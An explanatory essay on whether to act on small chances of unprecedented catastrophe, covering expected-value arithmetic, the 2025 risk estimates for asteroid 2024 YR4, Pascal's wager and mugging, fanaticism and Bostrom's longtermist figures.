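# Acting on small chances of unprecedented catastrophe

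## The form of the argument and the terms it uses

Some people argue that society should take precautions against a catastrophe that has never been observed, even if it is very unlikely, because the loss would be enormous. Scientists and philosophers have reasoned this way about the first atomic bomb, particle colliders, climate change, laboratory-made organisms and advanced artificial intelligence. The outcome they fear most is usually an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Critics sometimes compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

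The arguments share a structure, though their subjects have little in common. Writing out that structure makes it easier to find where two people disagree.

### The argument in steps

1. Some action, or a failure to act, carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe.
2. If the catastrophe happens, the loss is *L*.
3. A precaution would cost *C* and would lower the probability by an amount *d*.
4. The precaution therefore prevents an expected loss of *d* × *L*.
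5. So people should take the precaution if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*.

*L* and *C* have to be in the same unit, whether that is money, lives or something else.

Step 4 relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Sven Ove Hansson, 2005) gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each run a 0.1% risk of death in an operation. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, which is an average over many such operations. Expected values can be added. If an operation has a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07.

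Suppose that a fire would cost a warehouse owner $500,000 (*L*) and that the chance of a fire in any year is 2% (*p*). Sprinklers would cost $4,000 a year (*C*) and would cut the chance to 0.5%, a reduction of 0.015 (*d*). They would prevent an expected loss of 0.015 × $500,000 = $7,500 a year, which is more than they cost, so the owner should install them. If they cost $9,000 a year, the owner should not install them, even though the whole expected loss from fire, *p* × *L*, is $10,000 a year, because they would prevent only $7,500 of that loss.

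If *L* is large enough, even a very small *d* is enough to justify acting. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of fire is worth 50 cents to the warehouse owner, but the same reduction in the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people saves 1,000 lives in expectation.

Someone who rejects the conclusion can dispute any of the four quantities. The catastrophe may be less likely than the argument assumes, or the figure for *p* may have no basis. The precaution may make little difference, for instance because somebody else will go ahead with the dangerous project anyway, in which case *d* is small even if *p* is large. People can disagree about *L* because they disagree about what counts as a loss. *C* includes the benefits given up by taking the precaution, which may be far larger than its direct expense.

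Multiplying probability by harm is also open to dispute. A 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1-in-10 chance that 10 people die both have an expected value of one death. Hansson observes that there can be moral reasons to treat one as more serious than the other, and that supporters of a precautionary approach would put more effort into preventing the large, improbable accident. He adds that the calculation leaves out who bears the danger and who benefits, which matters to most people when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

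### Asteroid impact, where the probability has a basis

Asteroid impact is a useful contrast with the unprecedented cases, because astronomers can work out *p* from evidence.

Part of that evidence is the record of past impacts. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a body about 10 metres across hits Earth roughly once a decade. The explosions over Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013 showed the damage that objects 10 to 100 metres across can do to a region. Very large impacts are much rarer, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate that puts their annual probability at about one in a billion. It points out that governments still spend large sums on assessing the danger because the stakes are so high.

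Once astronomers have found a particular asteroid, they can estimate its own chance of hitting Earth instead of relying on an average impact rate. They use a theory of gravity and the measured positions and velocities of the bodies involved to calculate where the asteroid could be on a given date. Because the measurements contain errors, the result is a region of possible positions. The chance of impact is roughly the share of possible orbits that hit Earth.

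In 2025 the public could watch this method being applied to an asteroid called 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth, and automated systems soon found that some of its possible orbits led to an impact on 22 December 2032. Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), and a service called NEODyS, each calculated the chance of impact. By 21 January the figure was near 0.5% and rising. The three centres then compared how they handled the data, including how they weighted observations and which outliers they excluded. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), they decided that minor differences were acceptable but that their estimates should all cross 1% at the same time. The estimates did so on 27 January.

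The 1% threshold comes from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers, which warns governments at that level about any object larger than about 10 metres. An IAWN meeting summary (2025) records that the network had never had to send a formal warning before 2024 YR4. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (IAWN, 2025), dated 29 January, put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage possible up to 50 kilometres from the point of impact. It also forecast that by April the estimate might climb to a couple of tens of per cent, but would more likely fall back below 1%.

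A second body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), brings together the space agencies that would have to plan a mission to an asteroid. It becomes active when the chance of impact exceeds 1% and the object is larger than 50 metres. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), its members concluded on 5–6 February that it was too early for immediate action and that they would monitor the threat closely. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that IAWN agreed to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. Waiting had little downside, because a better estimate of *p* would be available before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft. The possible impact was almost eight years away, and telescopes could follow the asteroid until April.

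The figures below come from Farnocchia, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and the network's two notices, the second being IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 21 January | about 0.5% |
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
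| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% (1 in 26,000) |

The 3.1% impact probability was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% and had fallen to 0.001% by 25 February, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

A rise followed by a collapse is the normal pattern for an estimated chance of impact. ESA (2025) explained on the day of the peak that better measurements shrink the region of possible positions, so Earth fills a larger fraction of that region for as long as it remains inside. Once Earth falls outside, the chance drops quickly to zero. The asteroid was on much the same path throughout, but astronomers came to know that path better. The 3.1% was not a mistake, because astronomers who followed a hundred asteroids with that figure should expect about 97 to miss.

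One can check whether such alarms come too often against the record of past impacts. Farnocchia estimates that impacts of this size happen about every 5,000 years on average. If one in every hundred 1% alerts ends in an impact, there should be a hundred alerts in that time, or one every 50 years.

Astronomers took longer to rule out an impact on the Moon. When the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, the chance of one was about 4%. De Wit's team found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026, cut the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30, and calculated that it would pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. NASA (2026) again attributed the change to better knowledge of the asteroid's position. The latest account, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026),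 gives a diameter of about 61 metres and rules out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

Even for asteroids, an impact estimate can be refined only while further observations are possible. De Wit and colleagues consider a hypothetical 10-metre body on the same orbit. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, when the chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Without a space telescope, there would have been no new data to resolve the estimate.

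### What is missing when there is no precedent

If no event of the kind has ever occurred, *p* cannot be estimated from past frequency, and usually not by tracking an object's course either. *d* is also hard to estimate, because nobody can compare cases in which people took the precaution with cases in which they did not. Nobody has seen the damage, so *L* comes from theory. If the precaution is to give up a technology, *C* is hard to estimate too, because it includes the forgone benefits of something that does not exist yet.

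Hansson describes the same gap in ordinary engineering. Engineers learn how often an airbag fails by collecting statistics from accidents involving that make of car, but they have no such statistics for a new model with a substantially changed design. Nuclear reactors have been running for decades, but there have been too few severe accidents to estimate their frequency.

Engineers have tried to fill the gap by listing the chains of events that could lead to a disaster and combining the probabilities of the events in each chain. Hansson argues that no method guarantees a complete list, and that the events may depend on each other. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail in the same year, and each fails with a probability of 1 in 500. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000 (Hansson's text mistakenly has 1 in 25,000), but only if the failures are independent. Bad maintenance or high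 temperature could disable both valves at once, which would make the true probability higher. Hansson still thinks the exercise is worth doing because it exposes weak points in a system, but he does not accept it as a way to find the total level of risk.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" and "uncertainty" more narrowly than people do in conversation. Someone decides under risk if they know the probabilities or could work them out, and under uncertainty if they do not know them. Under great uncertainty, even the options and the possible outcomes are unclear.

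Hansson illustrates the range with a gambler and an explorer. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the probabilities and so decides under risk. An explorer entering a jungle where no human has been knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and so decides under uncertainty. The jungle may also contain dangerous species that the explorer has never heard of. The explorer faces great uncertainty about these, because he cannot guess at the probability of an event without knowing what the event would be.

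The risk from 2024 YR4 was close to a bet at roulette, where the odds can be calculated. Hansson thinks that decisions about new technology are more like decisions in a jungle, where the odds are largely unknown, and that risk analysts tend to treat them as roulette, a habit he calls the "tuxedo syndrome". He warns that it can create an illusion of control, in which analysts and the people they advise believe they know how large the risks are when they do not. The five steps make this habit easy to fall into because they require a value for *p*, and somebody will supply one.

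### Bounds and estimates

The probability used in the argument may be an estimate of the true value or an upper bound, which is only a figure that the true value does not exceed.

The Webb observations of 2024 YR4 include both a measurement and an upper limit, though for brightness rather than probability. In the telescope's short-wavelength channel, de Wit's team measured the asteroid's light at 4.1 nanojanskys (a unit for very faint sources), give or take 0.6. They did not detect it in the long-wavelength channel, so they could only conclude that its brightness there was below 2.5 nanojanskys. The true value could be 2 or 0.2.

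A record in which nothing has gone wrong works in the same way. Suppose a machine has run 1,000 times without a failure, and each run is independent of the others. If its failure rate were 1 in 100, a clean record this long would come up about once in 23,000 tries, so the engineer can safely rule that rate out. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, a clean record would come up more than a third of the time. It is also what one would expect if the rate were one in a billion, or zero. The record therefore gives the engineer an upper limit on the failure rate but no lower limit above zero. Ord and colleagues stress a further caution, that a calculated figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

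A precaution cannot lower a disaster's probability below zero, so the reduction *d* is never larger than the probability *p*, and any valid upper bound on *p* also applies to *d*. Suppose a disaster would kill a billion people and its probability is at most one in a million. A precaution could then save at most 1,000 lives in expectation. If the precaution would itself cause more than 1,000 deaths, the bound is enough to reject it. If it would cause fewer, the bound does not settle the matter, because the expected saving could be 900 lives or close to none. Showing that the precaution is justified requires a lower bound on *d*.

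## Pascal's wager and the mugger

The larger the loss *L*, the smaller the reduction *d* that someone has to show before a precaution looks worthwhile. Pascal's wager is the extreme case, in which the reward is infinite and any probability above zero is enough. A newer puzzle, Pascal's mugging, leads to almost the same result with finite stakes. Critics who call an argument about catastrophe "Pascalian" are comparing it to one of these two, which have different weaknesses.

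### The wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal set out the wager in a few pages of his *Pensées*. He held that reason could not settle whether God exists, and asked how a person should then live. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, put his answer in a decision table, with the person's options as rows and possible states of the world as columns. Wagering for God may mean believing in him or acting as if he exists. In the table, *p* is the person's probability that God exists, and *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* are finite values.

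| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f₁* | ∞ |
| Do not wager | *f₂* | *f₃* | finite |

The expected value of wagering is (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f₁*). Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so the total is infinite whether *p* is a half or one in a trillion. Not wagering has only a finite expected value. Anyone who maximises expected value and gives God's existence any chance must therefore wager. They can avoid this conclusion within the table only by setting *p* at exactly zero. Hájek and Jackson think this may be dogmatic, since the evidence against God could hardly be that decisive.

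The same arithmetic is a problem for Pascal's argument. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does a plan to wager only if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. Hájek has argued that perhaps everything a person could do carries some chance of ending in a wager for God, in which case Pascal has given no reason to choose one action over another.

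A second difficulty, the many-gods objection, is that the table includes only one god. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If that god has any probability above zero, refusing to wager also has an infinite expected value, and the two options tie. The tie holds even if Pascal's God is far more probable than Professor God, because in Pascal's arithmetic a 90% chance of an infinite reward is worth no more than a 10% chance.

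Almost everyone would prefer the 90% chance, and some philosophers have changed the arithmetic so that this option ranks higher, which also solves the coin toss problem. But anyone who accepts this change has to ask which god is most likely to exist, and Pascal had hoped his argument wouldn't need evidence about that.

### The mugger

The finite version first appeared in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post about a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

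Yudkowsky chose such a number because a standard way to assign probabilities to untested hypotheses gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is. Since 3↑↑↑↑3 can be described in a few symbols, the stranger can make the threat vastly worse while hardly lengthening its description, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that such threats would override everything else in the calculations of an AI that followed the rule strictly. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the reasoning.

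*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue, with a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man would repay ten times the money at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the man has that much.

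The mugger then claims to have magic powers that let him grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the man will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands the wallet over.

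Making the stakes finite removes the faults that came from infinity. Making a plan depend on a coin toss now halves its expected value, as it should. The size of Pascal's probability also matters. If he had said one in 10¹⁹, the same offer would have been worth a tenth of a day, and he should have kept his wallet. But Pascal states his probability before the mugger names the prize, so the mugger can choose a finite prize large enough to outweigh whatever probability he states, whereas the wager relied on a single infinite prize to outweigh them all.

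The many-gods objection also has a counterpart in the mugger's case. Hájek and Jackson cite a suggestion by Hiller and Hansen that for every mugger there might be another who would give the same reward to someone who refused the first. The two possibilities cancel if they are equally likely, but with finite stakes they have to balance almost exactly, because a prize of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would magnify the slightest difference. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also argued that the possibilities cancel, writing that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might equally cause countless deaths in some other world. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If so, the mugger's promise is weak evidence that he will deliver, and the possibilities don't cancel.

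### Fanaticism and a chain of good trades

Pascal gave up his wallet because he accepted a view that philosophers call fanaticism. It holds that for any sure good and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be must accept this view.

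A series of trades that each look reasonable can lead to fanaticism, which most people find absurd when they first hear it. Suppose someone holds a ticket that will certainly save one life. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99% chance of saving ten lives. Each later trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, so the next ticket has about a 98% chance of saving a hundred lives.

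| Trades accepted | Probability that the ticket works | Lives saved if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.9, so each looks good. After a thousand trades, the holder has swapped a certain rescue for about a 4 in 100,000 chance of a rescue 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger.

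The pattern comes from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, where the devil offers a dying person longer and longer life at slightly worse odds. After 50,000 trades the chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must give one of three responses to trades like these:

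- A reckless theory endorses the whole chain. Recklessness is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects a trade somewhere along the chain. At that point no increase in the prize, however great, can make up for a slight drop in the probability.
- An intransitive theory approves of each trade but not of swapping the first ticket for the last. It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

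Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the discussion of intransitivity to others. A common objection is that intransitive preferences can make people easy to exploit. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, would pay a small fee for every trade and another to return to the start, ending up with the original ticket and less money.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity, which may look like common sense because a person can stop trading at some point. They start with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the machine behind it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance that the machine fails and saves only 999. This seems a clear improvement. The next change raises the prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³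 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, a large enough prize has made up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%, which a timid theory cannot always allow.

The paradox also arises with losses, which are the subject of arguments about catastrophe. A person who is timid about losses would, at some point, accept the risk of vastly more suffering in exchange for a very slightly lower probability of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to defend than timidity about gains, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

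### Capping value or ignoring small chances

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, the number that represents how good an outcome is. If the limit for Pascal is the value of a million ordinary happy days, no amount of happy life can be worth more to him than that. A promise with a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being kept is then worth at most one ten-billionth of a happy day, so he keeps his wallet.

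A limit of this kind makes the value of an action depend on unrelated things. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole world, and distant galaxies have already held vast numbers of wonderful lives. The total is then close to the limit, so improving hundreds of millions of lives now in extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible. Kosonen adds in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a very high limit would still allow choices that seem fanatical.

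People can also leave value unlimited and ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended modern versions. But the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The estimated chance of a very large asteroid impact is one in a billion per year. People who ignore anything below one in 100 million would ignore the danger in each year but would have to take it seriously over a century, when it adds up to about one in 10 million. If outcomes are described in enough detail, every possible outcome can fall below the threshold, including the outcomes of ordinary decisions.

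Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, so that it no longer depends on how finely anyone describes those outcomes. But the repaired rule also has an odd result. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above the threshold, even if the two probabilities differ by trillionths of a percent.

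### Dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to keep expected value for ordinary choices while letting people refuse the mugger. He proposes that the only requirement on a choice is that no other option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Hardly any decision theorist would defend choosing a dominated option.

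The rule alone permits far too much. It allows someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney shows that the rule becomes much stricter once people account for their uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains.

A gamble that saves two lives if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing avoids the loss. This can change if the person choosing cares about the total number of lives in the world and is unsure what that total is. For any given figure, winning brings the total up to it if the total was up to two lives short, and losing takes the total below it if the total was less than one life above. When the uncertainty is wide, the two-life range is about twice as probable as the one-life range. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching every figure, so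 it dominates doing nothing.

In Tarsney's worked example, a person is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of its central value. The person is offered a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life, some chance of saving two, and otherwise no effect. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%. Tarsney's rule requires the person to take it if that chance is above 25.226%, so the two thresholds are almost the same.

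They differ on long shots. With the same background, saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching some particular total by about 0.3 percentage points. A long shot cannot raise the chance of reaching any total by more than its probability of paying off. If that probability is below about 0.3%, the long shot cannot dominate the certain rescue, however large its prize, so the person may decline it.

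This protection weakens as the person's uncertainty grows. Tarsney considers his example's range far too narrow for someone who cares about all the value in the world. If the range were a million times wider, the threshold would drop from 0.3% to about three in a billion, and greater uncertainty would bring it even closer to zero. People who account for how little they know about the universe may therefore have to accept some very long shots.

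### Doubting the mugger's claim

One can also accept expected value and dispute the probability. Yudkowsky considered assigning a lower probability to any hypothesis that would take vast computing power to simulate, which would rule out most stories with 3↑↑↑↑3 people in them. This would solve the problem, but he doubted that it was true. It would also count against ordinary astronomy, since simulating real galaxies would take far more computing power than simulating tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

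The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more specific discount in a comment on the post, which Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* dates to 21 October 2007. He proposed being suspicious of anyone who claims to control what happens to a huge number of people. Yudkowsky later discussed a version he called a leverage penalty. If one person decides the fate of *N* people, very few of those *N* can be in that position, so anyone's starting probability of being in it should be roughly 1/*N*. Multiplying that probability by *N* lives gives an expected stake of about one life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

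Yudkowsky set out the main problem with the penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). For a number like 3↑↑↑↑3, the penalty is so severe that no evidence available to human senses could overcome it. Someone who applied it strictly would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after watching him tear open the sky. The penalty also counts against the claim, which may be true, that people alive now can affect a very large number of future lives.

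Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He argued that people should combine any estimate with what they already know about similar cases, and give the estimate less weight the rougher it is. Suppose that prior knowledge suggests an average value *m* with a standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely cases vary), and that a new estimate *e* has a typical error *t*. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is:

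(*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Suppose donations of a certain size do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new charity claims to do 100 units, with a typical error of 100. The adjusted estimate is (1/1 + 100/10,000) ÷ (1/1 + 1/10,000) = 1.01 ÷ 1.0001, or about 1.01 units, so the claim raises the estimate by only 1%. If the charity had claimed a million units, with an error of a million, the adjusted estimate would be almost exactly 1, because exaggerating a claim makes it less persuasive when the error grows in proportion.

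How well this works depends on the bell curve, which makes extremely good opportunities practically impossible from the outset. If the prior instead has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as values get more extreme, the formula may discount a big claim much less. With a fat enough tail, the adjusted estimate keeps rising as the claim grows. The formula also doesn't help with the chain of trades, because the odds of each ticket are known and there is no rough estimate to correct.

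*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a similar thought. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

### A defence of fanaticism

Because every alternative has drawbacks, some philosophers accept fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022, arguing that its strange consequences are easier to accept than the consequences of rejecting it. Kosonen presents a simplified version of one of his arguments.

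Suppose that people on Earth can choose between Safe, which adds one happy life for certain, and Risky, which has a 10% chance of adding 11. A distant planet, which they cannot affect, has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and a 9% chance of containing each number from 1 to 10. Risky pays off exactly when the planet has no happy lives.

When the lives in both places are added together, Safe gives a 90% chance of at least two lives and Risky gives 91%. For at least six lives the figures are 54% and 55%, and for at least eleven they are 9% and 10%. Both options guarantee at least one life, and Risky is one percentage point ahead at every higher total, so it stochastically dominates Safe.

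If events on a planet that nobody can reach should not affect choices on Earth, Risky must also be better when one considers Earth alone. By the same argument, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain. For any probability above zero, some number of lives is large enough to make the gamble better, which is the thesis of fanaticism.

Critics question the assumption about distant places. Kosonen reports a proof by Jeffrey Russell that the assumption contradicts stochastic dominance if it also covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson responds by limiting the assumption to places whose fortunes are statistically independent of the choice on Earth. Kosonen regards the debate as unsettled.

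Fanaticism has other unwelcome consequences. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 life to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A fanatic therefore prefers playing to any result the game could produce, and after winning would give up the winnings, and a little more, to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite good, as in Pascal's wager.

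A reader may conclude that the theory does not work for such cases. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, a reply to Beckstead and Thomas (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for setting the theory aside when it leads to paradox. People managed without it for most of history. Anyone who sets it aside would still need a way to tell when the stakes are too large for it, and arguments about catastrophe fall close to that boundary.

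### Muggers and long shots

In the unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that paying the mugger and backing a long shot are separate decisions, though most of this debate treats them as the same. He compares two offers, each costing pocket change. In the first, a stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children says he will hand it over if Los Angeles has snow at daybreak a week later.

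Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, yet he would refuse the stranger and accept the warlord's terms, and he thinks many people would too. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, so ignoring small probabilities does not explain the difference. He explains it by how well each outcome fits what a person believes about the world. Snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event of a familiar kind, whereas a successful spell would force the person to abandon their basic understanding of nature. He calls an outcome outlandish if it could happen only if theories the person hardly believes were true, and he argues that people may ignore such outcomes. The mugger then cannot win by promising more, since a large enough promise will itself be outlandish.

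The proposal still needs a threshold, because someone has to decide how little belief in a theory makes its consequences outlandish, and accepted theories have turned out to be wrong before. But it separates dangers that lack a precedent from dangers that would require new laws of nature. No human has seen an asteroid impact on the scale that killed the dinosaurs, but another one would be consistent with known physics. The section on self-replicating nanomachines covers what a bare possibility can establish when the science is less settled.

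### Four questions to ask of an argument

An argument is Pascalian when its conclusion rests on the size of the stakes almost regardless of the probability, so a small probability alone does not make it Pascalian. Four questions help to check whether an argument meets this description.

1. Would the conclusion survive any cut in the probability? Pascal's wager would survive every cut short of zero, and the mugger can repair his offer after each one by promising more. The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4 did not survive one: it ended when the estimated chance of impact collapsed.

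2. Does evidence support the probability? Bostrom's Pascal says "one in 10 quadrillion" because the mugger presses him for a number, and he could as easily have said one in 10 quintillion. The figures for 2024 YR4 rested on measurements, and new measurements could correct them.

3. Do opposite possibilities cancel it? If a god who punishes belief is as likely as one who rewards it, the stakes give no reason to choose either way. For a real precaution, the equivalent is a chance that the precaution itself brings about the disaster. People who can explain why one direction is more likely than the other have an answer to this, and people who rely only on the fact that something could happen do not.

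4. Is the demand unlimited? The warehouse owner should spend up to $7,500 a year on sprinklers and no more. Pascal has no such limit. The mugger can come back the next night with a bigger promise, and Hájek and Jackson note that any stranger in a crowd might, with some tiny probability, have the same powers and reward a gift in the same way. By the reasoning that cost him his first wallet, Pascal should be handing wallets to all of them.

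## Extinction and the size of the future

Bostrom's mugger could offer any prize he liked because he made it up. Some philosophers think the real stakes are on a similar scale, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today if humanity avoids extinction. Longtermists, who give great weight to how well the distant future goes, often argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore enormously valuable.

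### Bostrom's arithmetic

The best-known version also comes from Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he suggested that the future could contain 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, most of them lived by minds running on computers after humanity has spread through space. He then supposed that this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone could cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is:

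10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom gave the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is less than his figures imply. Either number far exceeds the number of people who have ever lived.

The table keeps the reduction in risk the same and changes the size of the future.

| Lives at stake | Probability that this figure is right | Expected lives saved by a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ |
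|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 1 | 0.00000000008 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁵² | 0.01 | 10³⁰ |

The conclusion depends mainly on the size of the future. The 1% removes only two of the 52 zeros, so it is less cautious than it looks. Even at one in 10³², the action would still save one life in expectation.

The middle row uses the number of lives from a scenario Bostrom called conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. For that scenario, he considered a larger reduction in risk, a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), which gives 10⁸ expected lives.

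This arithmetic doesn't show that anyone can achieve the reduction. Nobody could tell an action that lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰ from one that raises it by 10⁻²⁰, and the second would mean 10³⁰ fewer lives in expectation.

### A mugger who has read the research

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who uses this research to get a free drink. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He claims that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time, so Pascal must buy the mugger a pint.

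Pascal gives the plague story a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and, if it is true, gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, for a combined chance of one in 10¹⁵. The mugger has printed out papers by Bostrom and others suggesting that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out later anyway. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the mugger says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

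The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice will be like this one. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the same shop has calming blue branding, which might stop a future leader from making a rash decision. He suggests that such possibilities cancel out, but the mugger gives the familiar answer that they are unlikely to balance exactly.

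The parallel is closer for some arguments for reducing extinction risk than for others. It is close for Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰, because the argument depends almost entirely on the size of the future and no evidence supports the probability. It is weaker for someone who believes, on evidence, that a danger is substantial and who can explain how a precaution would reduce it, since Pascal made up both of his probabilities.

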